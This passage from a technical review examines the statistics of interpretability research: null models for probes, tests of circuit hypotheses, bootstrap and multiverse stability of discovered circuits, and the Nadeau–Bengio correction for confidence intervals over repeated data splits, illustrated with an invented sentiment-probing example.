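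Control tasks remain in use, and a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as a standard baseline. Recent versions target the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when the researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the step. One control gives all activations from the same step a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the step. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step, so the step doesn't help a probe tell them apart. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is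 chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the probes pick up something besides the step.

### Tests for circuits

The same reasoning applies to claims about circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers believe carry out particular tasks. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built tests for such claims and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had compiled them into the network from a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

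Three of their tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do as well as the whole model, so each should beat the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed a margin of 10 points either way.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be statistically unrelated to that of the whole model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than irrelevant ones. To get a reference for "irrelevant", the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from them.

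| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-P (synthetic) | Compute the proportion of x's in the input | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-R (synthetic) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
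| Indirect object identification | Complete "John gave an apple to" with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed all three tests came from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without reducing their faithfulness, or how closely they match the whole model's behaviour.

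The published circuits did much better on two further tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random piece of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed when the random pieces could come from anywhere in the model.

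Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks. The indirect-object circuit easily beats the random null but fails every strict test, so calling it "significant" means little unless the reader knows what it was compared with.

Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not contradict the ideal, and a test with little power lets bad circuits through. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens for equivalence and independence. They also found that the circuits were sensitive to changes in the experimental set-up, and comparing a circuit with a null model does not show whether it is stable under such changes.

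### The cost of null models

One objection is that null models add too much computation to studies of many large models, which already require a lot. Méloux and colleagues reply that no retraining is needed. Some nulls need one pass through the network or less, shuffled labels can reuse stored activations, and 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05. In the invented study, 20 random copies with 12 layers and five splits would need 1,200 probes in addition to the original 60. Linear probes on 800 sentences take little computation to fit, so most researchers could do this for a small model. For a very large one, running 20 random copies over the data would take more computation, but still far less than training the model again.

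A comparison with too few null models can be inconclusive. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how well the activations of different networks match recordings of human brain activity. On one benchmark, networks trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than random-weight networks, with a p-value of 0.018 that rose to 0.145 after correction for 12 tests. The same networks scored 0.053 higher than networks trained on code, and the p-value for this slightly smaller gap was about 0.00000002. The random networks varied much more than the code-trained ones, and judging from the statistics, there were probably only about three of them. Testing more random networks would have been an easy way to find out whether the first gap was real.

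Researchers can also use a null model without running a significance test. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same probes to compare every model of brain-wave recordings with a "random-init twin", which has the same design but random weights. It also includes a much simpler baseline based on signal strength in five frequency bands. Five seeds were too few for a rank test to reach significance, so the researchers used a heuristic and called a gain clear if it exceeded twice its standard deviation across seeds. The comparison with the twin still shows how much of a score came from training, which an interval around the trained model's curve alone could not.

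### Whether a random network is a fair comparison

Another objection is that random networks are the wrong comparison because they may be too easy to beat. Training changes the size and distribution of the activations, so a trained network could differ from its random copies for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Méloux and colleagues accept that beating a random network is "a low bar".

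A random network may also be too hard to beat. Heap and colleagues observe that it still performs a basic form of computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, so a probe that reads sentiment from it is detecting information that is there. A trained layer that discards some word identities in favour of more abstract features can therefore be less accurate than a random one, as the second layer of ELMo nearly was. Equal accuracy does not prove that the trained network failed to learn the property.

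Both complaints are good reasons to choose a null that fits the claim, but not to go without one. If the claim is that the middle layers build up sentiment from the words, a network with random layers and trained embeddings is a better null than a fully random one, because it keeps the trained representations of the words. The claim that sentiment is readable at layer 6 is not about training, so shuffled labels are enough to test it.

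### Several explanations that fit equally well

Beating a null model rules out only one alternative. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem and illustrate it with a tiny network. Its input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Suppose a researcher asks which parts are responsible and tests each candidate by setting the other parts to 0. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly, so all three explanations would beat a random null by the same margin.

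A richer experiment can separate the explanations, but a preference for the simplest one cannot, since A and B are interchangeable. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the explanation that names only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that names only A in the same way. Only the explanation with both parts fits both results.

Layer-wise probing can also beat a null model without showing where a network computes a feature. A sentiment probe at layer 6 would do better on a trained network than on a random one whether the trained network computes sentiment at that layer or carries it forward from layer 2. More null models would not distinguish these cases, but interventions on particular layers might.

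Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics to them. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of these improvements, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that the field has adopted one at a time. They reply similarly to people who judge explanations by their practical usefulness, arguing that an empty explanation can also score well on a usefulness benchmark that has no null.

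### The exemption for exploratory work

Méloux and colleagues do not apply their framework to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Their view is therefore closer to that of researchers who call their trends descriptive than their paper's title suggests. Both sides could accept curves drawn to choose a layer for further study.

They disagree about papers that draw a conclusion. The invented paper states that language models represent sentiment most clearly at mid-depth, which is a general claim rather than a suggestion for the next experiment. To meet the dead-salmon standard, it would have to include the corresponding curves for copies of each model with random weights. If those curves also peaked in the middle, the models' agreement could come entirely from their shared architecture and the words in the sentences, rather than from anything they learned about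 sentiment.

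## The view that stability matters more than p-values

A finding can beat every null model and still change when the researcher collects new sentences or alters an analysis setting. Some researchers therefore regard an interpretability result as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and think that a paper should report how much the estimate varies under such changes before it reports any p-value.

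Most of the evidence for this view comes from circuits rather than layer-wise curves. Researchers can draw a language model as a graph whose nodes are the multi-layer perceptrons and the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention). An edge links one node to a later node that takes its output as input. A circuit is a small set of these edges.

### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), three of the four researchers behind the dead-salmon paper, make the argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They break the search for a circuit into three steps:

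1. Take a sentence such as "The book on the table" and a corrupted version such as "The books on the table", which calls for a different verb. Run the model on the original, but replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the corrupted version. The change in the model's output is the edge's score.
2. Average each edge's score over a dataset of such pairs.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages.

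The scores vary a lot between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With the faster approximation that researchers often use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The averages can be reliable despite this spread. An edge with a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.0016 (0.05/√1000) over 1,000 independent inputs. But step 3 turns the averages into yes-or-no decisions, so a tiny shift can push an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

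### Overlap between resampled circuits

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search on each new dataset. They did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three standard tasks. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

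The mean Jaccard index was 0.56. Two 200-edge circuits with this overlap would share about 144 edges. The mean was 0.80 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts and 0.79 when they generated new datasets.

These averages hide large differences. Under the bootstrap, the index ranged from 0.33 for one Llama model to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. For the five model-task combinations included in both averages, the bootstrap average is only about 0.43.

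Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges vary more from sample to sample than the general mechanism does. But their comparison of bootstrap samples with newly generated datasets is hard to interpret. A bootstrap imitates drawing new data from the same source, so it should give roughly the same overlap as new datasets of the same size. The generated datasets probably differed from the originals in some other way. For one Llama model, the circuits for completing "John gave an apple to" disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap and on 15% with the generated data.

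They suggest that researchers report the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in their own bootstrap results reaches that threshold.

### A multiverse of 15,840 analyses

A bootstrap changes the data but keeps the method, whereas a multiverse analysis, which comes from psychology, runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports how much the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to circuits in GPT-2 small. The work was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst with the same tools would write an incompatible one.

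Mahale registered the plan in advance and took every setting from a published implementation. The settings covered seven choices, such as how to score an edge and how to judge a finished circuit. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, called specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the acceptance rule.

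A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mostly uses and how many components it has. With three layer bands and three sizes, there were nine possible statements. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that lead to a given statement, the sum runs over all nine statements, and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. It would have been about 89% if all nine statements had been equally common.

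| Layers named in the statement | Few components | Moderate number | Many components | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 47.9% |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 8.5% |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 43.6% |

The disagreement about layers is the most serious for layer-wise research. For the same model and task, nearly half of the analyses attribute the behaviour to early layers and nearly half to late layers. A paper that reported only one of these analyses could have stated its conclusion with confidence.

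Much of this split follows from circuit size. Of the circuits with many components, 84% point to early layers, while 74% of those with few point to late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27% of pairs differed in whether they pointed to early or late layers. That is much less than 73%, but still a lot for a claim about where a model does something.

### Why there is no p-value

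Mahale computed no p-value across specifications because they form a designed grid, not an independent sample. A test that treated them as independent could give a tiny p-value for a trivial difference, and adding a sixth seed would make the p-value even smaller without providing any evidence about a second model.

Mahale computed a 95% interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, by resampling the specifications 10,000 times. The interval covers uncertainty about which specifications from this grid enter the calculation, but not about other models, other tasks or methods outside the grid. It is narrow because the grid is large. Mahale regards the flip rate as a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible methods, but those methods might agree with the most common statement and lower the rate.

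One of the four ways of judging a circuit accounts for 52% of the specifications that produced a statement, because the acceptance rule rejected most circuits under the other three. A more even mix of the four could have changed the split between early and late layers.

### Why a fixed seed changes so little

Mahale also calculated how often statements would still differ if all analysts agreed on one of the choices.

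| Choice that analysts agree on | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge a circuit | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| What replaces the signal on removed edges | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Which objective the edge scores measure | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| How strict the acceptance rule is | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| How to corrupt the prompts | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
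| Random seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

The seed in this study determines which prompts the analyst samples, so it resembles the random split in a probing study. If all analysts used the same seed, the flip rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their other choices would still vary as widely, so the mixture of statements would be nearly the same whichever seed they used.

This does not prove that a band over seeds would be narrow, because the overall mixture would also stay the same if the seed changed the statements erratically within each setting. But a researcher who plots such a band holds every other choice fixed, so even a narrow band leaves out the disagreement those choices cause.

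The same could happen with a layer-wise curve. Suppose that in the invented example the curve peaks at layer 6 in all five splits, and the researcher then tries 12 versions of her analysis, using three ways of combining the activations of a sentence's words, two probe settings and two scores, accuracy and selectivity. The curve peaks in layers 5 to 7 in seven versions and in layers 10 or 11 in the other five. Two versions picked at random would have a 1 − (7 × 6 + 5 × 4)/(12 × 11) = 53% chance of disagreeing about whether the peak is at mid-depth, even if the five splits agreed perfectly within each version. In Hewitt and Liang's actual study of ELMo, the choice of score did change which layer was better, with the first layer ahead on accuracy and the second on selectivity.

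### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits with different edges may still do the same computation, because a network often has several routes for the same information. If so, low overlap between circuits would be no reason to doubt the finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and repeated each extraction three times with new words.

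In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three repetitions. Yet the circuits did as well on data from the other repetitions as on their own data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The circuits therefore work on new data, but they may not reach the answer in the same way.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. In all but the smallest model, the researchers inserted activations from a sequence in one frequency band into a run on another band. The model then gave the first sequence's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their method can detect different mechanisms when these exist, they also trained small networks to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on the first word. Circuits for one rule had an accuracy of 0.999 on that rule and 0.58 on the other.

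Mahale tested the same objection by checking whether two circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, about what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This reply is weaker than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right on about half of the examples, so many of them may barely do the task. Even the circuits that were right 95% of the time had a kappa below 0.05, but two circuits that share a mechanism could still fail on different borderline examples.

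Makou and colleagues mostly kept one method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Both results would make sense if circuits from the same method are interchangeable but circuits from different methods often are not.

A result from Makou and colleagues shows why a small p-value is not conclusive. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits helped 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on that band than on the others, a significant difference in all five models. But the difference depended on how the researchers replaced the signal on removed edges. With zeros, the gap was at most 1.2 points, though the larger models could then hardly do the task. With averages, the gap grew to between 5 and 7 points in the three largest models but was no longer significant. The researchers suspect that the original advantage came from the replacement method, but the results with averages leave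 this open.

### Steadier than random, on one model

Mahale's circuits overlap more than random circuits would. The median pair has a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but the index for two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would be about 0.003. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. A finding can therefore be more stable than its null model predicts and still be too unstable to support a claim about layers.

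The comparison reverses when circuits of all sizes are pooled, with a flip rate of 73% for the discovered circuits and 68% for the random ones. Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more touch every component of the network, so they all lead to the same statement. Mahale presents this as a warning for any multiverse analysis whose settings select objects of different sizes.

Mahale's study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Méloux and colleagues found lower overlap in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, including on the task that Mahale studied. This suggests that results will not be more stable in larger models, though Méloux and colleagues used only one family of methods.

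### Reducing the variation

Some of the variation comes from crude estimates, which better methods can improve. A common approximation moves the input from the corrupted sentence to the original in several steps and averages how sensitive the output is to an edge, giving each step equal weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) modify this approximation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the edge's signal changes during it.

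Suppose the signal rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the sensitivity is 0.2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the sensitivity is 2. The common method gives the edge a score of ½ × (0.2 + 2) = 1.1, and CEAP gives it 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38. When Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, the circuits from CEAP overlapped across the sets at least as much as those from the common method.

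A better estimate cannot remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for single prompts and found that, in GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no circuit edges in common. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, but Méloux and colleagues averaged their circuits over whole datasets and left this task out of their paraphrase test. If the model handles templates differently, an average over templates describes a mixture, and the unstable result is a finding about the model.

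Other researchers keep only the parts of a circuit that survive repetition. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, search for a circuit in what remains, and let the runs vote on each component. If the vote is too close, the method makes no decision about that component. For the others, it guarantees with high confidence that changing up to r examples would not alter the decision:

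r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the share of votes a decision must exceed and p is the probability of deleting each example. With both at 0.9, r is 4, so the guarantee covers any four additions, removals or replacements, but each run uses only about a tenth of the data.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) varies the analyst's pruning thresholds instead of the data and keeps the edges that appear under every setting. The settings have to cut the graph in different ways, because if each setting's circuit contained the next one, the edges common to all would be the smallest circuit, and the other settings would add nothing. Parekh notes that an edge's stability score holds only for the chosen family of settings. Similarly, the guarantee in *Certified Circuits* covers changes to the data but not to the method.

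### Stable averages and unstable features

The same problem affects the automated labelling of features in sparse autoencoders, where one language model describes a feature and another scores the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of this procedure in two models: the text corpus, the random draw of example sentences, the model that writes the description, and the description's wording. On all four scoring methods, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. For one method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

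The average scores gave little sign that the scores of individual features were unstable. With the most stable scoring method, the average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.15. This correlation is close to 1 when each feature keeps its own score and close to 0 when it does not. With three of the four methods, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

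Averages over examples can mislead in a similar way. An informal forum post from 2024, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes an experiment on steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The average effect rose smoothly, but a considerable fraction of the examples moved the opposite way.

Results can legitimately vary between corpora, because a feature may respond only to certain kinds of text. That doesn't explain variation between random draws from the same corpus, so van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws before comparing autoencoders. They ask for an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the best features of at least twice the chance level. Their estimates come from one layer in each model and a single scoring model, so the exact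 percentages may differ elsewhere.

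## What a confidence interval over repeated data splits covers

A 95% interval covers only the kind of variation that its procedure repeats. Many bands on layer-wise curves come from repeated splits of one dataset, so they reflect only variation in how the researcher divides the sentences she already has. Her claim is usually about sentences of that kind in general, and the ordinary interval is too narrow for that claim.

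In the invented example, the five splits gave the probes at layer 6 of model A a mean accuracy of 0.85 and a standard deviation, s, of 0.016. The textbook 95% interval for the mean of five values is

mean ± 2.78 × s/√5

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual two because five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The resulting interval is 0.85 ± 0.020, but the formula is meant for independent values, which these five are not.

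### Why more splits make the interval misleading

Each split tests the probe on 200 of the 1,000 sentences. Two random test sets share 40 sentences on average, and two training sets share 640. If the dataset happens to contain too many easy sentences, all five scores will be too high, and comparing them will not reveal this.

The problem gets worse with more splits. The standard deviation s of the scores across splits stays at about 0.016 however many splits there are. The usual standard error, s/√J for J splits, falls from 0.007 with five splits to 0.002 with 50 and 0.0002 with 5,000. The researcher could run 5,000 splits overnight without labelling any more sentences. She would then know very precisely the average score over all possible splits of these 1,000 sentences, but another 1,000 sentences would have a different average.

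*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty with an exact formula. Sampling variance comes from which sentences the researcher happened to collect, and split noise comes from how she divided them. Using more splits reduces only the split noise. The spread between splits of one dataset also measures only the split noise, so an interval calculated from that spread alone omits the sampling variance, which is the larger source of uncertainty when there are many splits.

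### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

The standard repair comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They estimate the missing part from the sizes of the training and test sets:

1. Imagine repeating the whole study with new datasets. Each split's score has some variance σ² over these repetitions, and the scores of any two splits have a correlation ρ.
2. The mean of J such scores has the variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). With more splits, the second term shrinks to zero but the first stays.
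3. The sample variance s² comes from the differences between the scores, and whatever the scores share cancels out of those differences. On average, s² is therefore σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ².
4. Dividing the variance of the mean by σ²(1 − ρ) gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). On average, then, s²(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) equals the variance of the mean.
5. The correlation ρ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio suppose that the probe's result on a test sentence depends on that sentence and on the size of the training set, but not on which sentences the training set contains. Two scores are then correlated only through the test sentences they share, so ρ = n_test/(n_train + n_test), and ρ/(1 − ρ) = n_test/n_train.

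The correction therefore replaces s²/J with

s²(1/J + n_test/n_train)

In the invented example, n_test/n_train is 200/800 = 0.25. The correction raises the standard error from 0.007 to 0.016 × √(0.2 + 0.25) = 0.011 and widens the interval to 0.85 ± 0.029, 1.5 times its uncorrected width. With 50 splits and the same s, the uncorrected interval would be about ±0.0045 and the corrected one ±0.017. Even with unlimited splits, the corrected standard error would not fall below 0.016 × √0.25 = 0.008.

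If the approximation in the last step holds and the scores are roughly normal, the uncorrected 95% interval would contain the true value about 86% of the time with five splits and only about 41% of the time with 50.

The correction multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 + J × n_test/n_train):

| Number of splits | 10% of data held out for testing | 20% held out | 25% held out | 50% held out |
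|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction in a simulation where they could estimate the true answer. They drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000, and did this 500 times. Each time they trained a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier and ran tests at the 10% level. A sound test at that level would reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time.

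The uncorrected test over 15 splits rejected true hypotheses at a rate they call "ridiculously high". They show the rate only as a curve, but it can be estimated from their formula. With 150 training and 30 test examples, s²/15 is four times too small, and the test would reject about 39% of true hypotheses. With 150 of each, s²/15 is 16 times too small, and the test would reject about two-thirds.

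The corrected test rejected at a rate that was not significantly above 10%, or only barely so. In the more usual design, which trains on nine-tenths of the data, it was mostly accurate and sometimes slightly conservative. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

They also proposed a second method, which makes no assumption about ρ. The researcher randomly divides the dataset into two halves, runs all the splits within each half, and measures how far the two halves disagree. The halves share no data, so their disagreement reflects sampling variance as well as split noise. She repeats this with five to ten random halvings. The intervals tend to be too wide because each probe trains on less than half the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, consider them typically much too wide.

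### A check that needs no splits

As a simple benchmark, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.85 tested on 1,000 independent sentences has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) = 0.011. The uncorrected standard error over 50 splits is 0.0022, which would take about 25,000 independent sentences to achieve. The researcher has only 1,000, so the uncorrected figure must be wrong.

The corrected standard error over five splits, 0.011, agrees with the benchmark partly by luck. At this accuracy, s should be about 0.023 on average, but here it was 0.016. Five splits would give a value that low about one time in four. With s at 0.023, the corrected standard error would be 0.015 over five splits and would approach 0.011 as splits were added. The correction fixes the formula but not errors in the estimate of s, which are often large with only five splits.

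Five random splits do worse than the benchmark because they use the data unevenly. On average, about a third of the sentences (0.8⁵ = 33%) are never in a test set, while others are in two or three. Five-fold cross-validation divides the sentences into five equal groups and tests on each group once, so it tests every sentence exactly once. O'Connell and Speiser prove that cross-validation of this kind has the smallest variance of any design with the same training size, apart from terms that usually become negligible in large datasets. If the choice of training sentences has little effect, their formula gives five random 80/20 splits 1.8 times the variance of five-fold cross-validation. Both methods fit five probes per layer, so a layer-wise study can get the lower variance without fitting more probes.

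### What cross-validation estimates

With five folds, the researcher could ignore the spread between folds and apply the benchmark formula to the 1,000 test results as if they were independent. This is the standard interval for cross-validation, and Bates and colleagues show that it can also be much too narrow.

One simulation study generated 1,000 datasets, each with 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. It used ten-fold cross-validation to estimate the error of a logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the stated coverage. They were too narrow because the errors in different folds are correlated, since each observation is used to test some models and train others.

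The simulation is an extreme case, but probing often comes close to it. Activations in a 12-layer language model commonly have 768 dimensions, and the researcher in the invented example trains on 800 sentences. Her benchmark of 0.011 could therefore be too small. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the correlation from additional fits, and its intervals had roughly the right coverage in many of their examples. Linear probes train quickly enough to make the additional fits practical.

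They also prove that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. Given the features, the estimate is statistically independent of the error of the model in hand. The same is true of a single split into training and test data. So although it is natural to read 0.85 as describing the particular probe that the researcher will go on to use, it may better describe the average probe trained on data from the same source.

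This matters to someone who wants to deploy one probe, for example to monitor a model. For a layer-wise curve, the average is arguably the better target, because the claim is about what a layer contains, not about one fitted probe. But the average depends on the amount of training data. The interval 0.85 ± 0.029 is for probes of this type trained on 800 sentences from this source, and with 8,000 sentences the whole curve could be higher.

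### Where the correction goes wrong

Nadeau and Bengio's approximation ignores which sentences were in the training set. Work from 2026 has made it clearer when this is harmless.

O'Connell and Speiser give an exact condition for the correction to be right, again ignoring terms that usually become negligible in large datasets. The effects that an observation has through training must balance in a particular way. In large samples, they do when the researcher scores a model by the same loss it was fitted to minimise, such as log loss for logistic regression. Most probing papers fit by log loss and then report accuracy, so the condition need not hold and the corrected interval can be too wide or too narrow. In one of their simulations, designed so that training effects would not vanish, these effects made up 45% of the leading part of the variance.

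Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured what extra splits are worth for different learning methods. They asked how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of many splits. If the Nadeau–Bengio approximation were exact and a fifth of the data were held out, the answer could never exceed five, because the dataset is only five times as large as the test set. They tested this on simulated regression data with 1,000 training examples and 200 splits:

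| Method | How many times larger a single test set would have to be |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear method) | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (many randomised decision trees) | 4.9 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | about 10 |
| Regression on random features | about 15 |

Repeated splits help more when a method's predictions change a lot with the training set, because models from different splits make different mistakes on the same example and the mistakes partly cancel. Overlapping test sets then share less information than the approximation assumes. This suggests that the corrected interval is about right for linear probes and may be too wide for probes with a hidden layer.

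The second inference is less secure. Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's true score before measuring the noise, so their figures exclude variation in the true score across training sets. An interval for the average probe must also account for that variation.

They also offer a way to tell early whether more splits will help. For each pair of splits, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two probes' errors on the sentences that both tested. She averages these correlations and multiplies by the share of data held out to get a number ω. The gain from K splits is then roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω). If two linear probes always fail on the same sentences, the correlation is 1, so ω is 0.2 when 20% of the data is held out. The formula then gives a gain of 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200, and ridge regression gained 4.1 and 4.8. Across 663 simulated set-ups, ω calculated from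 only three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain from 20 splits.

The correction is less well justified for cross-validation, because Nadeau and Bengio derived it for splits drawn independently. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (He and Yan, 2026) shows that with K folds it is exact only if the correlation between the folds' scores is 1/K. If the scores of five folds were uncorrelated, the corrected interval would be 1.5 times as wide as it should be.

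He and Yan studied whether a model can pick out the patients who benefit most from a treatment, using simulations in which the treatment had the same effect on every patient. A test at the 5% level should then find a difference 5% of the time. The corrected test found one 3.7% of the time with five folds, which is too cautious, and 12.1% of the time with 50 folds. The uncorrected test did worse in both cases, at 11.2% and 19.3%.

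In their setting the statistic does not follow a normal distribution, because the model learns only noise and each fold helps determine the noise used to predict the other folds. Changing the interval's width therefore cannot fully correct it. Their theory extends beyond medicine to other statistics of this form. A linear probe at a layer with no information about the label seems to be such a case, so the intervals at the flat, chance-level end of a curve would be the least reliable.

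### How researchers report their splits

Few of these refinements have reached probing papers, where five splits are common. Some papers, such as *RAPTOR*, report a standard deviation, which shows how much the splits differed, but a reader may mistake it for a confidence interval. With five random splits and a fifth of the data held out in each, the half-width of a corrected 95% interval is about 1.9 times the standard deviation.

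Mavani and colleagues, in their study of the forecasting model Toto, report a 95% half-width from the t distribution with each mean over five splits. They correctly describe this uncorrected interval as measuring "variability across resplits of one corpus" and as "descriptive rather than a significance test", and few papers are as clear.

The correction to the researchers' half-widths should use the fraction of the data in each test set, 15%, because the correlation between splits comes from the overlap between their test sets. With ρ = 0.15, the term to add is 0.15/0.85 = 0.18, and the half-widths grow by a factor of about 1.4. The probe's score for how often a series was sampled would change from 0.766 ± 0.024 to 0.766 ± 0.033. Using the actual set sizes, 422 series of measurements for testing and 500 for training, would give n_test/n_train = 0.84, which is too large because the researchers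 capped the training sets and left much of the data unused.

Papers on other machine-learning topics apply the correction more often than probing papers do. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) tests how well a few benchmark scores predict the others. He divides language models at random into ten groups, five times over, which gives 50 splits that each hold out a tenth of the models. Smola writes out the corrected interval in full and notes that it is 2.6 times as wide as the naive one.

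Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, report intervals with the Nadeau–Bengio correction from ten splits, each holding out a quarter of the data. They warn that the intervals describe variability between splits of their fixed set of training runs, and do not show how well the results would generalise to a new population of runs.

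The warning is partly too cautious. An uncorrected interval measures variability within a fixed dataset, but the correction is meant to cover new samples from the same source. The warning does hold for a different source, which no interval over splits can cover. An ordinary collection of runs would be a different source, because Naik and colleagues deliberately gathered many runs close to the line between success and failure.

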